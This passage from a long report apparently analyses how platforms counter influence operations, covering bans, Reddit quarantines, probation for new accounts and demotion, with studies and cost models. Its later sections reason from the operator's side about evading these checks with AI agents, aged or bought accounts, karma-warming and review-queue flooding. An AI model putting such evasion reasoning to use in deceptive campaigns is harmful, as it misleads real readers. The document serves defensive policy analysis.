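Parler later tightened its own rules. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) found that toxicity fell significantly among existing users, who also shared fewer articles from conspiracy and pseudoscience sites but more links to other questionable sources. Some users moved to Rumble, Gab and Telegram.

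Much of this research does not cover Telegram. In their work on banned influencers, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Urman and Katz, which found rapid growth on Telegram that coincided with mass bans of far-right figures, and warn that banned users are harder to track on less public platforms. The Reddit studies follow communities whose leaders directed them to public websites, so the results may not hold for people who scattered into private channels.

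### Users who stay on both platforms

Co-active users, who post on both a mainstream and a fringe platform, can bring habits from the fringe platform back to the mainstream one. Russo, Verginer and colleagues (2022), in *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms*, looked for this effect among nearly 70,000 members of r/The_Donald, r/Incels and r/GenderCritical. The last of these was a forum hostile to transgender people, and its members moved to the site Ovarit.

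Researchers matched usernames to identify 1,478 users active on both Reddit and another platform, then paired each with a member of the same forum who posted only on Reddit and had similar toxicity, interests and connections before the ban. Over the next 18 weeks, toxicity on Reddit rose in both groups, but it rose more among the users active on both platforms. The extra increase was 23% for r/The_Donald, 41% for r/GenderCritical and 20% for r/Incels. For r/The_Donald, the gap between the groups widened by about 2% a week.

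The timing is consistent with the new sites having caused the change. Most co-active users (84%) first posted on the fringe site between weeks 8 and 12, and the gap started to grow faster after about week 8. Among former members of r/The_Donald, those who did more of their posting on the new site also became more toxic on Reddit. But people chose when to join, and some may have joined because they were already getting angrier. Matching people on their behavior before the ban cannot rule this out.

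The researchers could identify only about 2% of the members they studied as co-active users. They argue that their estimates are too low because they missed people who had changed their usernames, so some of the "Reddit-only" users were probably co-active too. The effect on Reddit as a whole was probably still small, unless co-active users wrote far more than everyone else.

The effect of a ban may also depend on which other forums Reddit closed at the same time. After Reddit banned r/The_Donald and r/Incels, their co-active users spent a growing share of their time on Reddit in similar forums. Russo and colleagues found no such drift for r/GenderCritical, perhaps because Reddit closed about 2,000 other forums along with it, leaving its members few places to regroup. The researchers suggest that platforms could discourage co-activity by making posts from a banned forum's members less visible.

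### Who moves

*Understanding Online Migration Decisions Following the Banning of Radical Communities* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) examines r/The_Donald and r/fatpeoplehate and treats migration as two decisions: whether to post on the new site, and whether to keep posting on Reddit as well. Only people who moved faced the second decision, and the statistical model accounts for this.

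People whose posts had been more toxic or emotional were more likely to move. For r/The_Donald, a 20% increase in toxicity raised the probability of moving by 8%. People who posted in only a few forums, or in forums similar to the banned one, were also more likely to move, since they had less reason to stay on Reddit. Contact with people who had already joined the new site made no clear difference to the initial decision to move.

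Users who moved were much more likely to keep posting on Reddit too if they had exchanged replies with early migrants or had wide interests. Among r/The_Donald users, those who left Reddit had been more toxic than those who stayed on both sites. Reddit thus lost some of its more toxic users but kept better-connected ones, who could carry material back from the new site.

### Fewer people, harsher posts

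Suppose the jump in toxicity on thedonald.win applied to all its posts, not only those about favorite targets. The site had 46% as many posts as r/The_Donald, and toxic posts were 1.42 times as common, so the total number of toxic posts was:

0.46 × 1.42 ≈ 0.65

This is 35% fewer than before. Toxic posts would have had to become more than twice as common to cancel out the loss of activity. A spillover onto Reddit as large as the one Russo and colleagues measured would reduce the gain but seems unlikely to reverse it.

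Post counts are a poor measure of danger, though, because a few hundred people who plan violence can do more harm than thousands who trade insults. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, who studied the two Reddit forums, say it is unclear whether halving a community's activity is worthwhile if each user becomes 10% more toxic. For propaganda, the loss of newcomers is a strong reason for bans, because a site that strangers rarely find has fewer people to persuade.

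Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also argue that platforms that ban communities should do so early. A ban stops a community's growth, so the sooner it comes, the fewer people can move. r/The_Donald had more than four years to grow, and its moderators spent the last eight months advertising their backup site to a forum where thousands of people posted every day. However, a platform that acts early will have less evidence and will probably close more forums that would have caused no serious trouble.

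### Operators follow the audience

Operators can move to other platforms without being banned. The Iranian network with the invented political scientist spread from X to Facebook and Instagram in the summer of 2025, according to The Record's *Iranian influence operation using fake personas to deceive US Instagram users disrupted* (2026). The operators were adding places where Americans might see their posts, and nothing in the article suggests that X had forced them off.

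Meta detected the network late that year, partly through its links to Iranian operations it already knew about, and removed its roughly 300 accounts and Pages before they had gained a large following. The operators had easily moved their personas to a new platform, but they had to build an audience there from scratch. David Agranovich, Meta's director of global threat disruption, told reporters that such operations "often try to build credibility first" and need time to change their message and build new infrastructure.

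An operation that runs on several platforms leaves more traces. Investigators who find a persona on Instagram can look for the same name, photograph or group of supporters on X. But Meta can't close accounts on X, so if those accounts stay up, Meta's removals only shrink the operation.

Operators also spread their work across AI companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a returning operation, probably from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently intended for other models.

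### Fake journalists and fake institutions

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns that had placed their messages with real organizations. OpenAI named them "Bogus Bylines" and "Dark Clark".

In Bogus Bylines, Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered articles about the US–Iran conflict to small and midsize publications. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI found nearly 100 articles, published or republished in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles, write pitches to editors, and generate batches of social media comments in English and Persian. The comments got few likes, views or replies. OpenAI couldn't identify the operators but thought they might be a company working for a client.

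Dark Clark was the Russian operation behind the fake research center in Latin America. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators said they had impersonated a Peruvian education authority and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one of these events took place. A Polish news site picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

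Much of this account comes from the operators' reports to their superiors, and OpenAI found that the operators sometimes took credit for events they hadn't caused. Still, OpenAI concluded that campaigns aimed at established media had apparently reached more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

Banning accounts does little about an article that an outlet has already published. OpenAI closed the ChatGPT accounts, but the articles stayed on the publishers' websites. Publishers and readers who share such an article on Facebook use real accounts, so Meta's rule against networks of false identities doesn't apply to them. Each publisher, including any outlet that republished the article, has to decide for itself whether to take it down.

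Publishers responded differently. Middle East Monitor, a British site, had run at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors, according to NBC News reporting cited by NPR. It has since taken down the author pages. Daily Kos, an American progressive site, lets anyone post in its community section without review. Its rules prohibit pretending to be someone else, but the fake author's posts were still up when NPR reported on them. OpenAI didn't name any of the publications, so readers of the others had no easy way to check for fake authors.

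The cost formula can help compare planted articles with fake accounts. Suppose one in a thousand of that outlet's 2 million followers reads a planted article, which gives it 2,000 real views. In the earlier example of model-written posts, those views would cost about $1 at the baseline. If the platform closed each account after three days and views grew with an account's age, they would cost about $70. An article that cost $20 to write and place, including the pitches that editors rejected, would be cheaper than posts only in the second case. Faster removal of fake accounts may therefore lead operators to plant articles instead. The formula counts all views equally, but readers may trust a magazine more than a stranger's comment, so some operators might plant articles even when posts are cheaper.

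Editors also limit how much an operation can publish. Bogus Bylines placed about seven articles a month, though a model could have written that many in minutes. Clemson researcher Darren Linvill told NPR that AI had helped the Iranians write text that looked authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar operation would have struggled to do so a few years earlier. Editors may now have to verify freelancers' identities, since good English is no longer much evidence that a writer is genuine.

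### What a move costs

The number of daily posters in r/Incels dropped by about four-fifths on the day the community moved to its own site. A human community can lose members to the old site's other forums, but an operator who moves automated accounts doesn't lose any this way. The operator does have to buy new accounts and rebuild personas, but software can do most of that work.

The operator's real followers, however, stay on the old platform unless they choose to move, so views on a new site at first come almost entirely from strangers. Fringe platforms have fewer users to reach, and on sites like Gettr most of them already agree with one another, so an operator who wants to change minds has little reason to follow banned users there. An operator might still post on a fringe site in the hope that co-active users will carry the material back to Reddit or X, where the platform would have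 no fake account to remove. Russo and colleagues measured how such users behaved but did not trace where their material came from, so it is not known whether this happens.

In 2024, OpenAI's Ben Nimmo said that AI helped operators produce more and translate better but did not solve their main problem, distribution (Michigan Public, 2024). In Bogus Bylines, the same operators used the same model for comments that almost nobody answered and for articles that reached readers of established publications, whose editors had agreed to publish them.

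## Quarantining communities and accounts

Quarantining a forum on Reddit lets its members keep posting there but stops other people from coming across it, whereas a ban forces members to move or give up. Quarantine therefore keeps an influence operation that runs its own forum from reaching the people it still has to win over. An operation that posts in other people's forums has no community of its own to quarantine, so a platform has to isolate its accounts instead.

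### What Reddit changes

Reddit introduced the first version of its quarantine in 2015. According to Vice's *Reddit is planning to quarantine its most toxic communities*, a quarantined forum earned no revenue, and only people who opted in from a registered account with a verified email address could read it. Reddit revised the policy in September 2018. According to the announcement, quoted in Boing Boing's *Reddit 'quarantines' white supremacist, incel, holocaust denier, and other gross subreddits* (2018), visitors would see a warning page, the forum would still earn nothing, and it would no longer appear in search, recommendations or general feeds such as Popular. Reddit might also limit sharing and crossposting (reposting something from one forum in another).

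Copland adds in *Reddit quarantined* that these forums disappeared from their subscribers' feeds until each subscriber opted back in. The announcement mentions only feeds that don't depend on subscriptions. If Copland is right, some members may have stopped posting simply because they no longer saw the forum on their front page.

Reddit wanted to keep people from seeing offensive material by accident and hoped the public warning would make members "reconsider their behavior". In its message to r/TheRedPill's moderators, Reddit recommended a university center for the study of masculinity. A senior moderator replied with a long post in which he accused the center's head of excusing violence against men and challenged Reddit's chief executive to a debate.

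### Newcomers and members

Chandrasekharan and colleagues measured what happened to r/TheRedPill and r/The_Donald in the six months after each quarantine. They analyzed more than 85 million posts, about 11 million from the two forums and the rest from comparison forums. Copland compared the two months before and after the September 2018 quarantines of r/TheRedPill and r/Braincels, where some former r/Incels members had gathered.

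| Study | Forum | First-time posters | Posts | Hateful language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandrasekharan and colleagues | r/TheRedPill | Down 79.5% | Down 52% | No significant change |
| Chandrasekharan and colleagues | r/The_Donald | Down 58% | Up 4%, not unusual among the comparison forums | No significant change |
| *Reddit quarantined* | r/TheRedPill | Not measured | 38,344 before, 18,409 after | In 24.8% of posts before, 25.6% after |
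| *Reddit quarantined* | r/Braincels | Not measured | 405,955 before, 210,548 after | In 27.6% of posts before, 28.0% after |

There was no rush of curious visitors, although a warning page can make a forum more tempting. In r/The_Donald, the number of newcomers had fallen by about 60% before a moderator pinned a link to the backup site in November 2019, so the later migration doesn't explain the drop. Chandrasekharan and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of disappearing from search and feeds. Their count of newcomers probably includes some returning members, but so do the counts for the comparison forums, where newcomers fell much less.

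The members who stayed wrote as they had before. Copland's count of misogynistic posts in r/TheRedPill halved, from 9,504 to 4,710, because posting halved.

Some of that activity had probably moved. Eleven days after the quarantine, r/TheRedPill's moderators set AutoModerator, Reddit's tool for applying a forum's rules automatically, to pin a comment under every post. The comment sent readers to the moderators' own forum, and the moderators encouraged members to register there under their old usernames. Chandrasekharan and colleagues looked for pinned posts telling members to move and found none, perhaps because the message was in the comments. Copland had no data on how many people followed the advice. The moderators of r/Braincels did not organize a move, and some members were glad that outsiders would stay away.

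Quarantines don't seem to have led many people out of these movements either. Russo, Styzcen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?*, studied r/exredpill, a forum where people help one another leave them. After Reddit banned r/Braincels and r/MGTOW, a forum for men who had sworn off women, activity in r/exredpill was 88% and 65% higher, respectively, than a forecast based on similar forums. The quarantines produced no clear increase. Because r/exredpill is small, even these increases involved few people.

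Isolation has had similar results on the Fediverse, a group of independently run social media servers where an administrator can cut off all contact with another server. According to *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity* (2024), doing so had no measurable effect on toxicity, and the blocking servers didn't lose activity.

### Successive restrictions on r/The_Donald

Trujillo and Cresci (2022), in *Make Reddit Great Again*, followed r/The_Donald's 2,239 core users, the roughly 1% of everyone who posted there who had done so in each of the 30 weeks before the quarantine. Over the next 30 weeks, core users wrote 27% fewer comments in the forum than forecast from earlier trends, and all users together wrote 11% fewer. The table shows a 4% increase because Chandrasekharan and colleagues were estimating the immediate change. Posting jumped for about two days after the quarantine,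 as members argued about it, and then declined.

Core users' comments became less toxic immediately after the quarantine, then gradually more toxic, passing their earlier level after about six months. Toxicity had also been rising before the quarantine, and over the whole 30 weeks it averaged 6% below the forecast. Trujillo and Cresci conclude that the quarantine increased toxicity in the long run, but the more cautious reading is that it lowered toxicity for a while and the effect wore off.

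After the February 2020 restriction, only approved users could start new threads. The forum fell silent within weeks, before it was banned that June. In *One of Many*, Trujillo and Cresci (2022) counted core users' posts across all of Reddit over 30-week periods. The median was 1,051 posts before the quarantine, 711 after it, and 51 after the February restriction. The count has no comparison group, and many members had moved to thedonald.win by the last period. Individual reactions varied widely, with one user's output rising from about 1,400 posts to 10,600 after the quarantine.

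The core users who kept posting elsewhere on Reddit also shared a growing proportion of news from outlets with low ratings for factual reporting. These outlets accounted for 67% of the news articles they posted in other forums before the quarantine, 72% between the quarantine and the restriction, and 75% after the restriction. Some of the increase may come from the pandemic and the election campaign.

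In *Through Thick and Thin*, a master's thesis at the University of Washington, Brown (2024) doubts that the quarantine disrupted the community much. Brown mapped who replied to whom among 11,295 r/The_Donald commenters for roughly three weeks before and after the quarantine. The group exchanged slightly more replies afterwards (107,264, up from 103,643), and people who had received many replies before tended to receive many again. But Brown included only people who commented in both periods, so the data leave out everyone who quit or joined. The thesis is good evidence that the remaining members kept talking to one another, but it did not test whether the forum could replace the people it lost.

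### When the insiders are fake

Suppose an operator runs a forum in which AI agents write most of the posts and real people come to read and argue. The agents won't change their behavior, but a platform that wants to protect real readers cares mainly about how many more of them arrive, and the quarantines cut that number.

A quarantine also wastes any money the operator spends on fake popularity, such as the comments the Israeli network's fake accounts left on its own posts. On Reddit, a post from a quarantined forum cannot appear in Popular, no matter how many fake votes it gets.

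Quarantine works slowly, though. A hypothetical forum that gains 50 real members a day and loses 1% of its real members a day will settle at 5,000, where gains and losses are equal. If a quarantine cuts arrivals by 79.5%, as in r/TheRedPill, the forum will shrink toward about 1,000. With the 58% cut in r/The_Donald, it will shrink toward 2,100. Even with the larger cut, it has almost 4,000 members after 30 days and takes about 69 days to get halfway to the new level. An operator who has already built a large audience for an election two weeks away would hardly notice the quarantine, but the same quarantine in the forum's first month would stop it from becoming large.

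To check whether a quarantine had worked, the platform would have to count readers whose accounts have a long and independent history. Researchers counted newcomers to the human forums, but that method would fail here because an operator can send in new agents every day, and each would count as a first-time poster.

The operator can also open another forum under a different name. When Reddit quarantined a forum that spread Covid misinformation, Vice reported that the company had also banned r/rejectnewnormal and r/refusenewnormal for serving the same purpose as a forum it had already banned. Such names are easy to spot, so an operator who wants to stay hidden would choose a less obvious one and lose the readers who might have searched for the old name.

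### Isolating new accounts

When an operation posts in a forum it doesn't run, such as r/changemyview, quarantining the forum would punish its real members. The platform or the forum's moderators can instead let new accounts join but temporarily hide their posts from other people.

On Reddit, moderators can have AutoModerator remove or hold posts from accounts that are too new or have too little karma, a score based on other users' votes. Each forum sets its own limits, and moderators often keep them secret so that nobody can aim just above them. This is a kind of quarantine for individuals, because the account keeps working but the forum's readers don't see what it posts.

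Several Wikipedia editions use a review system called FlaggedRevs. Anyone can edit an article, but readers normally see the latest version that a trusted editor has approved. Edits from people without accounts, or with new or little-used ones, wait for approval. An account becomes trusted automatically once it passes thresholds that each language's editors choose. English Wikipedia has a narrower version, Pending Changes, which administrators turn on for particular pages after a burst of vandalism. It is milder than ordinary page protection, which stops new and anonymous users from editing at all. According to *Challenges in Restructuring Community-based Moderation* (2024), some editors objected that Pending Changes helped a page only after frequent vandalism.

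Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, examined FlaggedRevs in 17 language editions of Wikipedia. FlaggedRevs was very effective at keeping bad edits from readers. It had moderate effects at most on the number and quality of contributions, although there was some evidence that people without accounts contributed less. The researchers had expected people to take more care knowing their edits would be checked, but found little sign of this.

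Facebook has a setting that lets group leaders approve every post before it appears. *Post Approvals in Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) compared 8,767 groups that turned this setting on in 2021 with similar groups that didn't. Cheng worked at Meta, which supplied the data. Groups usually turned it on after rapid growth and a sudden rise in reported posts. Over the next four weeks, members published fewer posts, but each post drew more comments and reactions and fewer reports. On average, leaders didn't spend significantly more time in their groups, perhaps partly because the groups appointed more leaders, but in larger groups they did.

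### What reviewers can and cannot catch

Both studies measured how well review stops visibly bad material, such as vandalism or posts that members would report. Competent AI comments usually don't look bad in this way. The Zurich comments passed as human on r/changemyview, and a moderator reading them one at a time would probably have approved most of them. Reviewers also see only the post and perhaps the author's history, while the platform can see shared devices and payment cards. Volunteer review therefore protects much better against vandals than against patient propagandists.

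Operators can also overwhelm the reviewers. If 200 agents each submit 20 posts a day and a moderator needs 30 seconds per post, reviewing one day's posts takes about 33 hours. At a tenth of a cent per post, generating them costs the operator $4. The moderators would have to reject most posts unread, limit how many each new account can submit, or use software to sort them, and honest newcomers' posts would be waiting in the same queue.

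Newcomers may give up if their work doesn't appear. Tran and colleagues cite Hill and Shaw's earlier finding that even subtle increases in barriers to entry can reduce contributions from established participants as well as new ones. The Wikipedia results suggest that the loss from a review queue can be small, but a day's delay matters little for an encyclopedia article. It matters more to someone who opens an account to describe a flood in her town. A review queue would serve her better than a fixed 30-day age limit, because a moderator can approve her post within minutes.

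A fixed age limit tends to hurt people who respond to events more than people who plan ahead. Most influence operations plan ahead.

### A 30-day probation

The cost formula shows how much a probation period could add to an operator's expenses. Suppose that almost nobody sees an account's posts for its first P days. An account that lasts L days then has L − P useful days. If the operator leaves the account idle until the probation ends, the cost per real view is:

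K = c / ((L − P)·n·v) + g/v

An account that lasts 40 days has only 10 useful days if the first 30 are spent on probation. With the earlier illustrative values (an account costs $1, posts 20 times a day and gets five real views per post, and each post costs $0.001), it gets 1,000 views instead of 4,000. The cost of a million views rises from $450 to $1,200. If the platform requires the account to be active during probation, and the operator writes 20 posts a day that nobody sees, a million views cost $1,800.

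The table shows how much this depends on how long accounts last, assuming that they stay idle during probation.

| Account life | Useful days under a 30-day probation | A million views without probation | A million views with probation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 days | 1 | $523 | $10,200 |
| 40 days | 10 | $450 | $1,200 |
| 60 days | 30 | $367 | $533 |
| 365 days | 335 | $227 | $230 |

Probation hinders operators a lot when the platform removes most accounts soon after it ends, but very little when accounts survive for a year. It makes good detection more effective but can't replace it.

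The 40-day figure also assumes that every account lasts exactly 40 days. If each account instead runs the same risk of removal every day, and the average life is still 40 days, about 47% of accounts survive the probation and then last another 40 days on average. That gives about 19 useful days per account bought, and a million views cost about $730. Probation does more when the platform catches accounts early. With a two-week probation, the 21 Zurich accounts that Reddit caught within two weeks would have reached practically nobody.

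Accounts that depend on followers lose more than the table shows, because they can't attract followers while hidden. If views per post grow in proportion to the time an account has spent in public, cutting that time from 40 days to 10 reduces its lifetime views to a sixteenth of what they would have been.

### Aged and bought accounts

An operator who doesn't want to wait can buy an account that is already old enough. In the 40-day example, a fresh account costs $1 and gets 1,000 views. An aged account that skips the probation and then lasts 40 days gets 4,000, so it is cheaper per view at any price below $4. Sellers can age accounts by leaving them idle, which should keep the price low. Probation of any length can't raise an operator's costs by more than the extra price of an aged account.

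The accounts sold often don't work, which limits this trade. If only one in ten works, as IntelEye found, aged accounts listed at $1 each cost $10 per working account. An operator would then do better to open new accounts and wait for them to age, unless those failed just as often.

Operators can also age accounts themselves. To get 100 accounts a day through a 30-day probation, an operator needs to keep 3,000 in probation, which ties up $3,000 at $1 each, plus spares for those the platform removes early. The first batch takes a month, and after that there is no delay. Probation would therefore hamper an operator who wants to flood a platform the day after an invasion or the calling of a snap election, but one preparing for a scheduled vote can start earlier.

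A minimum account age is the easiest requirement to meet because the account can sit idle, as the ones Meta found in Pakistan did. Requiring karma forces an account to be active. A model can write 150 harmless comments for 15 cents, and other fake accounts can vote for them, but those votes link the accounts in a pattern investigators can look for. The software aimed at Malaysian politics already warmed up its accounts in a similar way, so some operators evidently think the effort is worthwhile.

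Reputation is harder to buy when it doesn't transfer between communities. Each Wikipedia language edition, for example, sets its own conditions for trust. If every Reddit forum counted only what an account had done in that forum, an aged account would have no reputation in a forum new to it. An operator who wanted to comment in 50 forums would have to earn a reputation in each, while most people would have to do so only in the few they care about. That would still be a nuisance for them, and many would not bother with a forum where they had only one question.

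A platform could also restart the probation when an old account becomes active after a long idle period, especially if it logs in from a new device in another country. This rule would probably have caught many of the long-idle bots that attacked Turkish Twitter trends. It would also catch a person who returns to Reddit after a year, on a new phone, to talk about something that has happened. For accounts like hers, holding the first few posts for review would do less harm than another 30 days of silence.

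## Demotion: showing posts to fewer people

Demotion lowers a post's position in people's feeds, so it can be partial and can last as long as the account does. Probation instead hides a new account's posts completely for a set time.

### How a penalty enters the score

Leerssen describes how Facebook fills a feed in three steps. The system gathers several hundred posts that a person might see, then scores each by how likely that person is to engage with it. Separate programs then lower the scores of posts they flag as spam, clickbait or other unwanted material. Leerssen argues that the law should treat this last step as demotion. Posts can also rank low after the second step, but only because the system predicts that the person won't be interested.

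The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a post's score is the predicted chance of a like, plus five times the chance of a comment, plus ten times the chance of a share, and that a penalty halves the total.

| Reader | Chance of a like / comment / share | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A follower of the page | 20% / 6% / 3% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| A stranger | 8% / 2% / 1% | 0.28 | 0.14 |

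If only posts above 0.20 reach the part of the feed people scroll through, the follower still sees the post and the stranger doesn't. The penalty mostly affects people with a weak interest in the page, much as a quarantine does. Halving the score doesn't necessarily halve the views, since a page read only by devoted followers might lose none, while one that depends on strangers might lose almost all of them.

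Platforms can also leave an item out of a feature altogether, which is called delisting. Twitter has dropped accounts from search results and search suggestions, and has moved some people's replies behind a "show more replies" button.

### Posts, accounts, domains and classes

A platform can demote a single post, everything an account publishes, every link to a website, or a whole class of content.

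Facebook first reduced the reach of individual posts that its fact-checking partners had debunked. It later extended the penalty to Pages, groups and websites. In *Taking Action Against People Who Repeatedly Share Misinformation* (2021), Facebook announced that it would demote all News Feed posts from people who repeatedly shared debunked material. An account penalty covers whatever the operator posts next, but the operator can escape it by switching accounts.

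A penalty on a domain, or web address, lowers the ranking of every post that links to it, including posts by real people. Ordinary users do much of the spreading, as they did on Twitter in 2016, and their posts linking to an operation's website stay up when a platform closes the operation's accounts. But domains are cheap, so an operator can promote another one.

Ranking changes that apply to a whole class of posts don't single anyone out. Leerssen gives the example of Facebook's "Angry" reaction, which at first counted for more than a like. Facebook later found that the reaction was associated with low-quality content and disinformation, and cut its weight to zero. Posts that relied on "Angry" reactions lost reach, even though no program had flagged them.

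### Facebook's penalties for repeat offenders

Vincent, Théro and Shabayek (2022), in *Measuring the effect of Facebook's downranking interventions against groups and websites*, tested a rule that a Facebook employee had described to a journalist, under which two "strikes" for false news within 90 days could reduce an account's distribution. The researchers couldn't see how many people viewed a post, so they counted likes, comments and shares.

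| Sample | Comparison | Median change in engagement per post or article |
|---|---|---|
| Groups whose administrators had posted Facebook's penalty notice | 30 days after the notice against 30 days before | −16% |
| 138 groups that had repeatedly shared false links in 2021 | Periods with two or more false links in the past 90 days against other periods | −31% |
| 275 websites with widely shared false articles | The same | −41% |
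| 168 websites with smaller audiences | The same | −47% |

None of these comparisons has a control group. But earlier work by Théro and Vincent found no such drop for groups in 2019 and 2020, before Facebook began enforcing the rule against groups, so the penalty is the most likely cause. The true effect may be larger, because the researchers had only some of the fact-checks that Facebook used and must have misdated some penalties. Vincent directs Science Feedback, a Facebook fact-checking partner that supplied some of the data.

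The groups' total daily engagement showed no trend over 2021, perhaps partly because the penalty was temporary. A group that spent a quarter of the year under a 31% reduction would lose only about 8% of its yearly engagement. Website engagement fell from mid-2020, but it fell on Twitter too, so Vincent and colleagues did not attribute the decline to Facebook's policy.

The groups that knew about their penalty barely changed their posting. They published a median of 14.4 posts a day before the notice and 11.9 after it, a difference that could be due to chance, and about 10% of their links went to low-credibility sites in both periods. At a conference covered by Rappler, Vincent said that some people who share false news by accident correct it, but that those who share it on a massive scale have no intention of changing.

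Facebook's notice told administrators that they could delete the false post to help restore their distribution, so they didn't need to change their behavior. Website owners could clear a strike by adding a correction. Vincent and colleagues suggested leaving half a strike on the record and counting strikes over longer periods, such as four in 360 days.

On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States, along with the demotion of posts that fact-checkers had rated false. It replaced the program with Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections, and notes do not lower a post's ranking. The company also said it was dropping most demotions of posts that its software predicted might break the rules, and would require more confidence before demoting the rest. It kept fact-checking in other countries at the time. The system that Vincent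 and colleagues measured therefore no longer operates in the US.

Meta's rules still allow it to demote content promoted through fake accounts, as well as accounts that repeatedly share certain falsehoods. The rule on fake accounts was always more useful against covert campaigns, because an account that poses as an American and posts opinions and memes contains few claims that fact-checkers can rate.

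### YouTube's borderline videos

In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, such as those promoting miracle cures or a flat earth, while leaving them on the site. According to Tubefilter's *YouTube Says Watch-Time On 'Borderline' Content By Non-Subscribers Has Dropped 70%*, outside evaluators, including doctors, judged videos, and YouTube used machine learning to apply their judgments to many more. After more than 30 changes that year, YouTube reported a 70% drop in the time Americans spent watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to. The company would not release the data behind that figure, according to WIRED's *YouTube's Plot to Silence Conspiracy Theories*.

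Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, studied YouTube's recommendations from outside the company. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, they took the latest video from each of more than 1,000 news and information channels and collected the first 20 videos YouTube recommended next, more than 8 million recommendations in all. A program then estimated from each video's text and comments whether it promoted a conspiracy theory. At the cutoff they chose, 78% of the videos the program flagged did promote one, and the program flagged 86% of all the videos that did.

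Conspiracy videos made up almost 10% of the recommendations at their peak in late 2018 and about 3% in early June 2019. The researchers also weighted each recommendation by the popularity of the video it appeared beside. By that measure, the share rose again after May 2019, and by February 2020 it was only 40% lower than when YouTube made its announcement.

The 40% and the 70% can both be right. YouTube's 70% was a fall in time spent watching, while Faddoul and colleagues' 40% was a fall in recommendations to a visitor who wasn't logged in, although most people are logged in. YouTube's announcement also came just after a boom in conspiracy videos, so some of the fall might have happened anyway.

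The recommended videos rarely covered the topics that YouTube had named in public (flat earth, miracle cures and the September 11 attacks), but they still covered QAnon and claims that NASA hides aliens. A propagandist could infer from this which subjects to avoid.

### Twitter's limits on state media

From August 2020, Twitter's policy was not to recommend or amplify accounts it had labeled as state-affiliated media. In April 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, it added a similar limit on government accounts of states that restrict access to information, according to Economichna Pravda's *Twitter lifts restrictions on Russian government accounts* (2023). People could still read these accounts but had to look for them.

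Twitter dropped the limits in spring 2023, under its new owner Elon Musk, without announcing it. The Telegraph ran tests and found the accounts of Vladimir Putin and the Russian foreign ministry at the top of some search results. DFRLab's *State-controlled media experience sudden Twitter gains after unannounced platform policy change* (2023) dates the change to about March 29, when several Russian, Chinese and Iranian outlets that had been losing followers began to gain them within days of one another. Twitter left its written promise not to amplify such outlets on its website until April 6.

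DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, looked at 42 accounts belonging to RT, China's CGTN and Iran's PressTV. The gains in followers were uneven. Two smaller RT accounts and six of CGTN's kept losing followers, and the researchers found no clear pattern in who benefited. RT Arabic grew only slightly, from just under 5.23 million followers to just over 5.24 million.

*Changes at Elon Musk's Twitter have supercharged views for Russian and Chinese propaganda accounts* (Klepper, 2023) reports an estimate by Reset, a London nonprofit, that Russian state media got 33% more views after Twitter lifted its limits on them in April 2023, or over 125,000 more per post. If so, their posts had been getting around 380,000 views each under the limits, about a quarter fewer than without them. The estimate is rough, because Twitter also removed its state-media labels that April and Musk was changing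 much else about the site. Still, the effect is about as large as one would expect for famous outlets with millions of followers, who saw the posts whether Twitter recommended them or not.

### What these reductions would cost an operator

Demotion lowers v, the real views per post, which raises both terms of the cost formula. The earlier illustration assumed a tenfold cut, far more than outsiders have measured. The table applies the measured reductions to the model-run operation that pays $533 for a million views.

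| Case | Reduction | A million views would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook groups | 16% to 31% | $635 to $773 |
| Twitter, state media | About 25% | $709 |
| YouTube, outside estimate | 40% | $889 |
| Facebook, websites | 41% to 47% | $904 to $1,006 |
| YouTube, its own estimate | 70% | $1,778 |

These comparisons are loose, because likes are a different measure from views and a state broadcaster may not behave like an account posing as an ordinary citizen. Only YouTube's own figure is large enough to more than double the operator's cost. Closing accounts after three days instead of 30 would multiply that cost by more than six. Demotion would have to remove about 85% of an account's views to match that increase, and outside evidence doesn't show any of these policies coming close.

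The policies were mild partly because they applied to real speakers, whom the platforms didn't want to silence. A platform can demote a suspected fake account much more heavily.

### What an operator loses by not knowing

Cost per view does not capture the main advantage of demotion over removal when accounts are cheap. When a platform removes an account, the operator knows to buy another. Suppose a platform identifies each account after three days, and the operator wants to keep one account working for a month. As before, an account costs $1 and publishes 20 posts a day, each costing $0.001 and getting five real views.

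| Platform's response on day 3 | Accounts bought | Total spending | Real views in 30 days | A million views would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, and the operator replaces the account at once | 10 | $10.60 | 3,000 | $3,533 |
| 90% demotion, which the operator notices a week later | 3 | $3.60 | 1,110 | $3,243 |
| 90% demotion, which the operator never notices | 1 | $1.60 | 570 | $2,807 |

Removal makes the operator spend nine extra dollars but doesn't reduce its audience. Secret demotion saves the operator money but cuts its views by 81%. An agent that hasn't detected the penalty keeps writing 20 posts a day for about ten readers. A government with a large budget would surely rather lose the nine dollars than the readers, at least in the weeks before an election, when it can't make up the lost time.

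Demotion works only while the operator doesn't notice it, and like removal, it depends on the platform correctly identifying the operator's accounts. A platform can demote on weaker evidence than it would need for removal, but its mistakes are harder to correct because people who don't know they have been demoted never send the appeals that, after a ban, show the company where its detector goes wrong.

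### Fake engagement and tests of reach

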